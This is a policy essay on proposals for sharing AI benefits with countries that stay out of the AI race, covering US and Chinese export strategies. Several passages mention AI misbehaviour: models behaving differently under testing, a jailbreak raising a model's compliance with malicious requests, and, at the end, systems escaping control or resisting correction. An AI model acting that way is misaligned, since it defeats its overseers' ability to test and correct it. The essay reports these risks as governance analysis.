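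This is an illustration, not a forecast. Under the seven-month conversion, each period lasts about six weeks, and the discount factor implies that governments value a benefit a year away at only 64 per cent of the same benefit today. The changes in the gap are more informative than its average. If seven months counts as two units, four months is about one unit and 14 months is four. Since 2023, the measured gap has therefore moved between distances at which the laggard would refuse a deal and distances at which the leader would refuse one.

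Unequal compute is a more serious problem, because Stafford and Trager assume that both states are equally likely to make a discovery. If the laggard's chance in the example drops from 0.4 to 0.3, the leader prefers to withhold its knowledge whatever the gap between them, because the laggard is less likely to win and slower to learn what only the leader knows. China may therefore have good enough models to be reluctant to stay out, but too few chips for the United States to want to share knowledge in return.

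China can also get capable models without an agreement. According to Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights were on average only four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 that July. The think tank's Chris McGuire considers it the most capable Chinese model and the best open one. A leader that shared year-old systems would be offering less than a laggard could download or already had. To make staying out worthwhile, it would have to share something scarcer, such as the methods behind its newest models or the compute to run them.

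## Proposals to share AI benefits if others stay out of the race

Stafford and Trager's model has two unnamed states, and represents the knowledge that one gives the other as a number. Several writers have proposed specific versions of this deal, in which the United States, usually with its allies, would share the benefits of AI with countries that stay out of the race or follow common rules. Most of these proposals date from 2024 and are modeled on Atoms for Peace or the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They differ most in what limits the United States itself would have to accept.

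### Five versions of the offer

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI developers, share the benefits, and keep advanced chips away from countries that refused to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a similar arrangement in more detail, with an inspection agency and a separate agreement on chip exports.

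Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was more concerned with military power. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente strategy" for dealing with autocracies once AI could outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, if only temporarily. It would use military superiority as the stick and AI's benefits as the carrot. Amodei called this "a bit analogous to 'Atoms for Peace'" in a passage quoted in Glenn Lockwood's annotated extracts from the essay.

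*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It proposes that the United States offer China a deal only once it is clear that the United States will win the race. The fifth proposal, strategic benefit sharing, is closer to a list of options than a plan. It covers what the US government could offer allies and rivals in exchange for cooperation on AI.

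| Proposal | Who offers | What they offer | What recipients give up | What the leader accepts | What happens to refusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | United States and democratic allies | Cheap access to AI models, computing capacity, training, cash | Frontier AI that fails common safety standards; supplying outsiders | The same standards, enforced by its own regulators | No advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing or high-risk models |
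| IAEA and NPT for AI | United States and the allies that make chips | Advanced chips, research help, access to AI | Frontier training outside an approved safety system | Regulation at home and outside monitoring, perhaps with inspections later | No large supplies of the best chips |
| Entente | Coalition of democracies | All the benefits of powerful AI | Competing with the democracies | No limit on its AI or its forces | Isolation, and a stronger military opponent |
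| Offer after victory | United States, once it is sure to win | Peaceful uses of superintelligence; non-interference | Dangerous AI development | A promise not to interfere | Rules backed by American military power |
| Strategic benefit sharing | US government | Money, monitored access to models, defensive technology, protection | Some high-risk development; stealing model weights | Nothing fixed, though it could promise not to build certain offensive systems | Loss of the benefits, and possibly sanctions |

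### Rules for the leader's own developers

Members of Chips for Peace could still train frontier AI models that met common safety standards, and the United States would have to hold its own companies to the same standards. If tests showed that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the common rules would determine whether and how its developer could release it. Each country would regulate less dangerous models under its own laws. The United States would therefore restrain itself as well as share benefits, although O'Keefe leaves the content of the standards open and does not propose a cap on how capable American AI could become.

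O'Keefe's proposal leaves most enforcement to national governments, because he doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Experts from a central organisation would carry out inspections, members would assess one another, and a country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its chip supply.

That threat would worry most members more than it would worry the United States. The allies control vital parts of the chip supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing them. But Belfield, who considers whether allies could withhold these supplies from an American AI project that excluded them, notes that the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence.

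O'Keefe also says the plan works best while private companies do most frontier development. A government may regulate its companies strictly but exempt its own military or intelligence projects, which would make the restraint weakest for the systems that other countries fear most.

Belfield would put firmer limits on the leader. Governments already identify the largest training runs by the number of calculations they use, and a common threshold in 2024 was 10²⁶. Belfield suggests that developers might one day need a regulator's approval before starting a run above the threshold, and that the run should go ahead only if the regulator is assured that the risks are low enough. An international agency would make these national rules consistent and check that countries followed them.

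Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not export large numbers of the best chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Article III of the NPT restricts nuclear exports in much the same way. Chips go out of date within a few years, so stockpiling them would not keep a country at the frontier for long. The country could still run its existing models on its old chips.

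Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies pool their money and conduct frontier training runs together. The U.S. government would probably make the final decisions, and chip makers might eventually sell their newest chips only to this project. Belfield ranks it above a private or purely national project for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last of the three for feasibility.

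China would have no place in the joint project, because of the risk of espionage, and probably none in the inspection agency either. This weakens one of Belfield's better arguments, that his agreement would give China a way to earn the best chips, which existing American controls deny it whatever it does. If the agency that certifies good behaviour consists of American allies, it is hard to see how China would get certified. In practice, the United States would be accepting limits on itself as part of a bargain with its allies.

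### Winning first and offering later

*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) quotes a plan for the entente to win over more and more countries and isolate its worst adversaries, until they too would be better off choosing to "give up competing with democracies" and take the benefits. Countries that joined earlier would have to support the coalition's strategy for promoting democracy.

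The Chinese government would have a strong reason to refuse some of those benefits, because they could be dangerous to it. Amodei imagined everyone carrying an AI that has superhuman skill at the work of Srđa Popović, a Serbian activist who trains protest movements, and that dictators would be "powerless to block or censor". Corr, who supports the strategy, is more explicit. China would first end its aggression towards its neighbours to get AI-enhanced goods and services, and AI would then defeat Chinese censorship and help citizens build a democratic movement.

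Aschenbrenner's proposal avoids that problem by including a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. He would also wait to offer the deal until the race was no longer close, because he thinks no treaty could hold before then. If a few months' lead could give a country a decisive military advantage, the temptation to cheat would be too great. He contrasts this with the 1980s, when the superpowers agreed to cut their arsenals but each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much from a secret crash programme.

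Aschenbrenner expects that China would have no option but to negotiate once it knew it would lose. The United States would still have a reason to offer something, since a desperate rival might attack its AI projects. He also wants the United States to have a lead of about two years so that it would have room to slow down, perhaps for six months, to make its systems safer. The United States would then be restraining itself, but it could decide when to start and when to stop.

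Aschenbrenner says that exchanging peaceful technology for non-proliferation, ultimately backed by American military power, is the only path "that's been shown to work". The nuclear record supports a narrower claim, since the Soviet Union helped write the NPT but kept its own arsenal. Aschenbrenner and Amodei propose that China stay out of the AI race, a kind of concession the United States never got from its main nuclear rival.

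### What Amodei and Anthropic wrote in 2026

Amodei returned to the danger of AI-enabled autocracy in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which proposes five defences. The first is not to sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. The others are to arm democracies with AI, limit how they use it at home, create an international taboo against the worst abuses, and watch AI companies closely. None of them offers benefits to a rival that withdraws from the race.

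The essay is much more about containment, though it does not withdraw the earlier offer. Amodei wants democracies to be strong enough to contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI, and wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". This is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference.

In 2026 Amodei went further on limits for the democracies themselves. He treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate, and wants great caution over fully autonomous weapons. He says democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". These limits on use are a form of self-restraint, but they mainly protect the democracies' own citizens and would not slow AI development or reduce the coalition's military advantage over China. Amodei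 rejects a general slowdown because he thinks authoritarian countries would carry on.

In its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic says it thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead in AI of 12 to 24 months if they tightened chip controls, adopted AI faster and stopped Chinese companies from "distilling" American models (training their own models on the American models' answers). It calls a lead a prerequisite for getting "favorable terms with authoritarian states". The paper's summary does not propose benefits for China in return for staying out of the race, though Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and believes they will go best if the American lead is large.

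Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to hold back, so it has a commercial interest in this policy. Its safety argument is still worth taking seriously, because companies in a close race have more reason to release models before testing them properly. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results.

A large lead might get the United States better terms, but it could also remove the country's reason to offer a deal. In Stafford and Trager's worked example, the leader stopped sharing once the laggard's delay reached 30% of the expected time to transformative AI. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. Its paper came out 31 months before the end of that year, so even a 12-month lead would be about 39% of the remaining time, which is above the example's threshold. The example is only illustrative, and it leaves out the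 fear of sabotage, which might make a real leader more willing to share.

### The missing weapons-grade line

A deal that offers benefits in return for staying out of the race has to specify what the recipient may not do. Nuclear inspectors can use fixed quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. PRCP (2024), a peace research centre in Prague, points out that a similar threshold for compute would keep changing, because better algorithms achieve more with the same chips.

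Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ calculations because a model of that size could help design a biological weapon. If better methods halve the compute needed each year, after three years a developer could build an equally dangerous model with an eighth of the permitted compute. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time, so that it still covers only the few largest models. That would avoid burdening smaller developers, but the rule would gradually stop covering models with capabilities that once required a frontier model.

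Chips are also less like highly enriched uranium than the name Chips for Peace suggests. O'Keefe acknowledges that they have far more harmless uses, so denying them to a country also denies it many ordinary benefits. Sophia Hatz and a co-author conclude in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* that the exchange is hard to arrange because there is no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material, and that nobody can yet reliably verify whether an advanced system is safe. They also worry that restricting chips could deepen international divisions and provoke the race it was meant to prevent.

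Their alternative is to define the forbidden thing by what a model can do. They draw on if-then commitments, which Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents as a way to prepare for dangerous AI without slowing development unnecessarily. In an international agreement, such a commitment could work like this:

1. Governments agree on a dangerous capability, such as helping an untrained person to make a biological weapon.
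2. They agree on a test for it and on the result that will count as a trigger.
3. Developers test their models, and carry on as normal if the trigger is not reached.
4. If a model reaches the trigger, its developer must put agreed protections in place before going further.

Hatz's capability trigger would normally bind the leading country first, because its models are likely to reach the dangerous level before anyone else's, whereas a ban on frontier development binds the countries that are behind. A government that wanted to use benefit sharing to avoid limits on itself would therefore gain little from Hatz's version, but rivals might be more willing to accept a rule that applied to everyone.

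Capability tests can come too late. Belfield notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen it. They can estimate the compute beforehand. Tests can also miss things. Amodei warns that models are known to behave differently in different circumstances. It would help to use both measures, choosing which models to test by their compute and what to do next by the results. But inspectors would still have to argue over what a test result meant, which they don't have to do when they weigh plutonium.

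Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested the IAEA as a guide for governing AI, but some critics reject the nuclear model altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues against it, as does Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), on the grounds that AI and nuclear technology are too different.

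Belfield responds to the common criticisms that states do not agree on how dangerous AI is, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. He expects tests of new models to settle some of the disagreement about danger, and considers the IAEA's record much better than its critics suggest. On software, he points out that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Many steps in making AI chips also have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between six and 59 for each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

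That is a good answer for training, but a finished model can fit on ordinary storage devices, and copying it takes little electricity. Belfield also admits that his proposals would make much less sense if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training across many sites.

### Why China might refuse second place

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethics or geopolitical preferences. He reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Chinese leaders would probably understand it that way too. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, observes that leaders of great powers often expect a country that falls behind in AI to lose its status. A leader who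 believes this will see promising to stay behind as accepting that loss.

Belfield sees three options for a rival that cannot win the race. It could accept American dominance, make an agreement, or threaten force, such as cyberattacks, a blockade or strikes on data centres. The entente is supposed to make the first two more attractive than the third. But more pressure also gives a rival more reason to act before its position gets worse. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, at least at the start.

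Amodei responds that the alternative is worse. If autocracies had equally powerful AI, he argues, the world might avoid conquest, but some governments could still repress their people permanently, because AI would replace the soldiers and police who might refuse orders. That is a serious reason to want the democracies to stay ahead, but it doesn't give the Chinese government a reason to agree.

Current Affairs, an American magazine of politics and culture, attacks dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It also objects to Amodei strengthening the US military, which it considers dangerous under the current president. Amodei accepts part of this criticism, warning that some democratic safeguards are already eroding and that governments could use AI against their own citizens. Other countries would have to judge the coalition by its actual members, which may change with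 an election.

Tegmark's deeper objection is that nobody knows how to control artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), so both sides could lose a race to build it. Amodei considers loss of control a real risk but rejects the view that it is inevitable, or even that first principles show it to be probable. If Tegmark is right, much of the danger would remain even if China stayed out of the race, because the winner's own system could cause a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner also takes this danger seriously and thinks a long lead is the best protection. But a lead protects people only if the leader uses it to slow down, and neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei would give other states the power to make it do so.

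Belfield thinks an allied project would frighten a rival less than a purely American one, because the United States would struggle to secretly persuade its allies and several companies to join a surprise attack. The project could also show the rival edited risk assessments and tell it when large training runs were due. This might reassure China that no attack was coming, though China would still be behind.

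O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join Chips for Peace. He warns that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China were allowed to join. China does not look close to building one, because Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. But if the United States waited until China had caught up, it would have much less to offer in return for China's cooperation.

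### Open models and other suppliers

Developers who publish the weights of strong models leave a leader with less to offer or withhold, because a government that refuses to join can download those models for free. O'Keefe also expects China to compete by offering aid with fewer conditions. Nuclear suppliers faced the same problem with India.

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that this threat was limited because businesses were using Chinese open models less than the leading closed ones, and Chinese companies seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. Two months later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. The trend toward withholding models may still be real, but a recipient that expects another such release has a reason to wait.

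Safety is a better reason to restrict open models than to expect recipients to prefer American ones. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That is a danger to the public, but a health ministry that wants a free model may not care much about it.

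Chips are harder to replace than models, because a downloaded model still needs hardware to run on. This favours offers of computing capacity over offers of access to a particular model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining controls on training compute with checks on who uses cloud services and limits on what they can ask a model to do. Together, these would be harder for a country to evade. The think tank adds that allies need to share the controls, since evasion tends to happen where countries' rules differ. Limits on queries would not help with a model running on a country's own machines.

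### Whether the leader would deliver

Recipients would have to trust the United States to keep sharing benefits after they had fallen further behind. This would be especially hard under Aschenbrenner's proposal, because he would make the offer when American victory was certain. He expects superintelligence to give an advantage big enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, so China would then have no way to enforce the promise of non-interference. An earlier offer would be easier to believe, but China would also have a better chance of winning and so less reason to accept.

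Strategic benefit sharing includes some partial remedies. The two sides could move in small, reversible steps. For example, China could halt a programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart the programme if the United States broke its word. Each side could leave money or other assets with a neutral party and lose them if it cheated. The United States could first build a record of keeping smaller promises. These remedies all work best while the United States still has something to lose.

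Recipients may find an ongoing supply of chips under Belfield's agreement easier to trust than a single large promise. They would need new chips every few years, American companies would want to sell them, and a missed delivery would be obvious. The seller could still stop deliveries at any time, as the United States did with India's reactor fuel.

Poorer countries have a different reason for doubt. O'Keefe notes that some feel the IAEA's benefit-sharing programmes fell short of their hopes. He therefore wants likely recipients to lead in deciding what Chips for Peace should give them, and thinks it will need a large budget and dependable funding. He also warns against giving them things they could keep after breaking the agreement, such as compute and model weights. But a recipient might reasonably point out that the benefits it could keep are the ones that would protect it if the leader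 broke the agreement.

Even if a leader delivers the benefits, giving more to countries that stop an advanced AI programme than to those that never had one may lead some to start a programme so they can be rewarded for stopping. Some governments may already have drawn a similar lesson from Saudi Arabia's nuclear deal. O'Keefe's plan should reduce this temptation, since a country could qualify for benefits by following the safety rules whether or not it had a frontier programme.

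The threat to withhold benefits may also be hard to believe. In one of the extracts that Lockwood published, Amodei wrote that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for poorer countries. A coalition that kept AI-designed medicines from a poor country because its government refused to sign would contribute to that failure. If the coalition supplied the medicines anyway, the government would have less reason to sign.

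## What each form of AI sharing gives away

O'Keefe would avoid giving recipients anything they could keep after breaking the agreement, but recipients have good reason to want such things. How far one offer can satisfy both sides depends on what the leader hands over.

### What the recipient can do and what the leader can undo

Dennis and colleagues divide AI sharing into development resources, finished systems and money. These categories are too broad to show what a leader risks by sharing. Development resources, for example, include both rented compute, which a provider can cut off, and training methods, which it can't take back once others have learned them.

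| What the leader shares | What the recipient can do with it | Help towards a frontier model | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Run or train any model | Large, if there are enough of them | No, but it can stop supplying new ones |
| Rented compute | The same, in someone else's data centre | Large, if the provider allows it | Yes, at once |
| Model weights | Run, adapt and copy one model | Some, as a starting point | No |
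| Training methods | Build its own models, if it has chips, data and staff | Large | No |
| Hosted access | Use a model on the developer's terms | Small | Yes, at once |
| Cash | Buy whatever others will sell | Depends on what is for sale | Only future payments |

Chips in a recipient's own buildings keep working if relations break down. A leader that rents out compute can choose how much control to give customers. Some cloud services let them use the hardware almost as if they owned it, while others offer only ready-made tools for building applications. The provider could also check what kind of work customers do and stop a large training run. Dennis and colleagues discuss chips with built-in controls, which might give a supplier similar power over hardware it has already sold, but they say the idea needs much more research.

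Someone who receives a model's weights gets a working model without the method that produced it. Running a large model takes a lot of hardware, though. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, these fill 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 18 of them just to hold the model.

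Methods for training AI models are most useful to a country that already has chips, data and skilled staff, the kind a leading country is most likely to see as a rival. Companies rarely publish everything another developer would need to repeat their work. Teaching people AI skills is safer for the leading country than it sounds, because many of those trained leave their home country. In 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there.

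Hosted access gives away the least, but it still helps a recipient a little towards a frontier model, because the recipient can distil the hosted model into one of its own.

A recipient can spend cash on AI, roads, or something the leader doesn't want it to buy. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for one leading training run could cost as much as $1 billion by 2027. A large enough payment could therefore fund a competitor, if someone would sell it the chips. The recipient may doubt that the payments will continue. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader stops paying once it is far enough ahead.

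Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, AI developers would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. They would make this promise before they knew whether they would reach the threshold. OpenAI made a similar commitment by capping its investors' returns, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Dennis and colleagues also describe a public fund that would own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would be harder to undo than a promise because it would own the shares that produce the income, though a government could still freeze them.

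### Recall against reliability

Suppose a health ministry can save $100 million a year with a hosted American model, or $80 million with a weaker open model on its own machines. If the provider suddenly cut off the hosted model, the ministry would lose $150 million before it could switch. (These figures are invented.) The hosted model saves $20 million more a year, so the ministry should choose the open one if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 20/150, or about 13 per cent a year.

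The ministry could also use the hosted model and keep an open one ready as a backup. If this reduced the loss from a cut-off to $30 million, the hosted model would be the better choice as long as the risk of a cut-off was below 67 per cent. But the leader's threat would be much weaker, because the ministry would lose only a fifth as much if it were carried out.

Many governments already had this worry in early 2026. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes fears that American companies have "kill switches" for the services they sell abroad. That February, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration supporting AI sovereignty, which it defined as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms.

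CNAS thinks the fears may be overblown but wants the United States to respond to them. It recommends subsidizing confidential computing, which lets a government use a cloud service without the provider seeing its data. This protects against spying, but the provider could still switch the service off. For governments that care more about control than the best performance, CNAS suggests American open-weight models.

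Keeping everything at home has its own risks. Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates knocked out two of Amazon's three data centres in the region and disrupted banking and payments. Amazon normally lets customers keep backups in other countries, but the Emirates' rules on storing data at home limited this.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had launched them only days before. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) adds that the order covered citizens of allied countries and foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic found it too difficult to restrict use by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

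The government cited national security. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says Anthropic did not take seriously enough a request to fix problems. A source close to the company denies that its executives were hard to reach and says they were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

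A recipient that promises abstention in return for help is supposed to be able to avoid a cut-off by keeping its promise. Better conduct by foreign customers would not have prevented this one, because it arose from a dispute between an American company and its own government. Lutnick's department was also unable to limit the cut-off to its intended targets, since Americans lost access too. Cutting off one country would be easier than excluding every foreigner. In January 2025, for instance, ChatGPT was already unavailable in seven UN member states.

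Rival suppliers responded quickly. Sakana, a leading Japanese AI company, advertised its new Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on national-security law, this was a deliberate response to US policy, and the withdrawal caused a loss of trust that will be hard to repair. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

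Sakana and Palantir both had something to sell, so their statements show what they thought customers feared, but not how many customers left. There is less evidence about governments. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology, but attributes this to a wider American move away from rules-based export controls. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials were discussing export restrictions of their own less than a month after the order. They may have been responding to the order, but they also had new Chinese models with strong hacking abilities to worry about.

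### What the United States asks of its customers

Meanwhile, the US government was promoting American AI abroad. Under an executive order from President Trump, the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose export packages combining hardware, data services, models, security and applications. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2026), the aim is to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology. American diplomats would offer the approved packages to foreign buyers, and the companies might get faster export licensing and help with financing.

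The notice's rules on content and ownership apply to the sellers:

- At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States.
- Americans should normally own at least 51 per cent of whichever company owns the model. An open-weight model can also qualify if a mostly American-owned company deploys and supports it.
- No company from a "country of concern", a category that includes China, may be a member, subcontractor or local partner.

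None of these rules requires buyers to stop developing frontier AI. In exceptional cases, a package may use a foreign "national champion's" models in that company's home country. A government could therefore buy American chips and security software while supporting its own model developer, which is nearly the opposite of giving up development in exchange for technology.

Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that companies could apply from 30 November for help with single deals, without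 offering a full package. The programme now has a list of packages to offer, but few results yet to judge it by.

The Gulf agreements involve much more hardware. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, with security and reporting requirements. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a larger agreement, announced on 23 November 2026, under which Qatar may receive up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, and up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company.

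The American-run data centres are a compromise between recall and reliability. The chips are in Qatar, but an American operator controls who uses them and must obey orders from Washington. QAI has more freedom with its share. Suppose each of its chips is only as powerful as an H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that during training. 100,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the regulatory threshold, in about 29 days. QAI would have enough compute, but it would still need the staff, data and methods to make a good model.

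The announcement mentions no promise by Qatar to stay out of frontier development. The conditions it mentions cover physical and remote access to the chips and checks on customers' identities, and the department will monitor compliance. A week earlier, the department had issued a rule on renting chips remotely. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule should stop people from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to certain outside data centres and requires licences for five more countries.

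Washington is asking its customers to keep American compute away from its rivals, especially China, but has not publicly asked them to limit their own models. That makes sense if it sees little danger in a Qatari frontier model. But China, the country whose limits on its own models would matter most to the United States, is getting restrictions instead of an offer.

### What China gives away

China presents its own programme as help for countries that American companies may neglect. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 includes support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to promote joint development and help coordinate rules. It would probably be based in Shanghai. Neither the resolution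 nor Li's proposal made help conditional on giving up frontier development.

Open models are the most substantial part of the Chinese offer. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged delegates to take a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source". China calls such models a global public good, according to IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*. Nobody can recall released weights, so China could hardly make them conditional on abstention.

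Publishing weights also serves China's interests. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains that publishing them partly makes up for China's shortage of compute and gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design their products around.

A recipient can keep a model it has downloaded but can't count on getting the next one. Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models. The strictest option discussed was barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Cheung and Wang expect a three-level system in which companies could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Beijing has also announced draft export controls. But Chinese companies were still publishing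 weights as of mid-August, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Recipients can also come to depend on the hardware, services and staff needed to run the model. A separate Lawfare article compares open weights with the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter foreign telephone markets. Ethiopia needed years and a second, competing Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network. The comparison is imperfect, because a country can run a downloaded model on any suitable hardware and replace it more cheaply than a telephone network. But a ministry that relies on Chinese chips, cloud services and engineers to run the model could lose them even though it keeps the weights.

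### Sharing without a bargain

Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets would spread AI anyway. Leading companies already sell hosted models in most countries, and people have downloaded Meta's open Llama models hundreds of millions of times. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, similarly argue that the American government should use its export programme as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A customer that could have bought the same package without the programme won't give up much in return for the offer.

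Markets do not give everyone access, however. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, which was 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling fast, but users also need an internet connection. About a third of the world's people lack a reliable one, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent of people were online in 2023.

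Sharing powerful models or the means of training them could also help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and the harm could cross borders. New developers at the frontier could make the race closer and so more dangerous. Dennis and colleagues accept that these harms might outweigh the benefits. The risk depends heavily on the form of sharing. Subsidising a tool for diagnosing crop disease does much less to spread dangerous capabilities than sharing the weights of a frontier model.

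Their warning about coercion applies more directly to a bargain in which recipients agree not to develop competing models. They list restrictions on such development among the conditions that could undermine a recipient's independence. They also describe how a powerful state could block a technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to ease the controls in return for concessions. American chip licences partly fit this description. The controls are aimed mainly at China, but part of what Washington offers Qatar is permission to buy chips with its own money.

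Some benefits can be shared before there is a deal. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with internet infrastructure and specialised applications for health, farming and public services. These bring recipients closer to a frontier model only indirectly, if at all, so the leader has little need to demand abstention or keep the power to withdraw them. Sharing them could also build trust for larger agreements later. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's moral argument also supports giving such help without conditions.

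The money committed to such work is small compared with the chip sales. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million through an international partnership to expand access to AI and train people in developing countries. The Qatar agreement covers chips worth tens of billions of dollars, which Qatar is rich enough to buy.

A leader may also gain from giving help without conditions. AI that detects new diseases or defends computer networks can stop a problem abroad before it spreads. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, because a collision could scatter debris into the paths of American satellites.

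## Proposals that limit the leader as well

None of the sharing described so far would make the leader's own AI safer. Even if a country gave away crop-disease tools, sold chips to Gulf states and persuaded every rival not to compete, its most capable system might still escape its developers' control. People who take this risk seriously have proposed agreements under which the leader would stop or slow down too.

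### Danger from the leader's own systems

The argument that sharing cannot replace self-restraint has three premises: that a catastrophic loss of control could begin in the leading country, that the harm would spread to others, and that having fewer competitors would not by itself make the leader careful. If all three are true, a bargain in which only the countries behind the leader stop leaves much of the danger in place.

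The first premise rests on how poorly developers understand their own models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can read a model's weights well enough to predict what it will do in a new situation, or edit the weights to give it a chosen goal. A capable enough model with the wrong goals might resist correction. The leading country would probably face this problem first because it has the most capable models.

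Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Many researchers think this is far too pessimistic, but worry about a smaller chance of catastrophe is common. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

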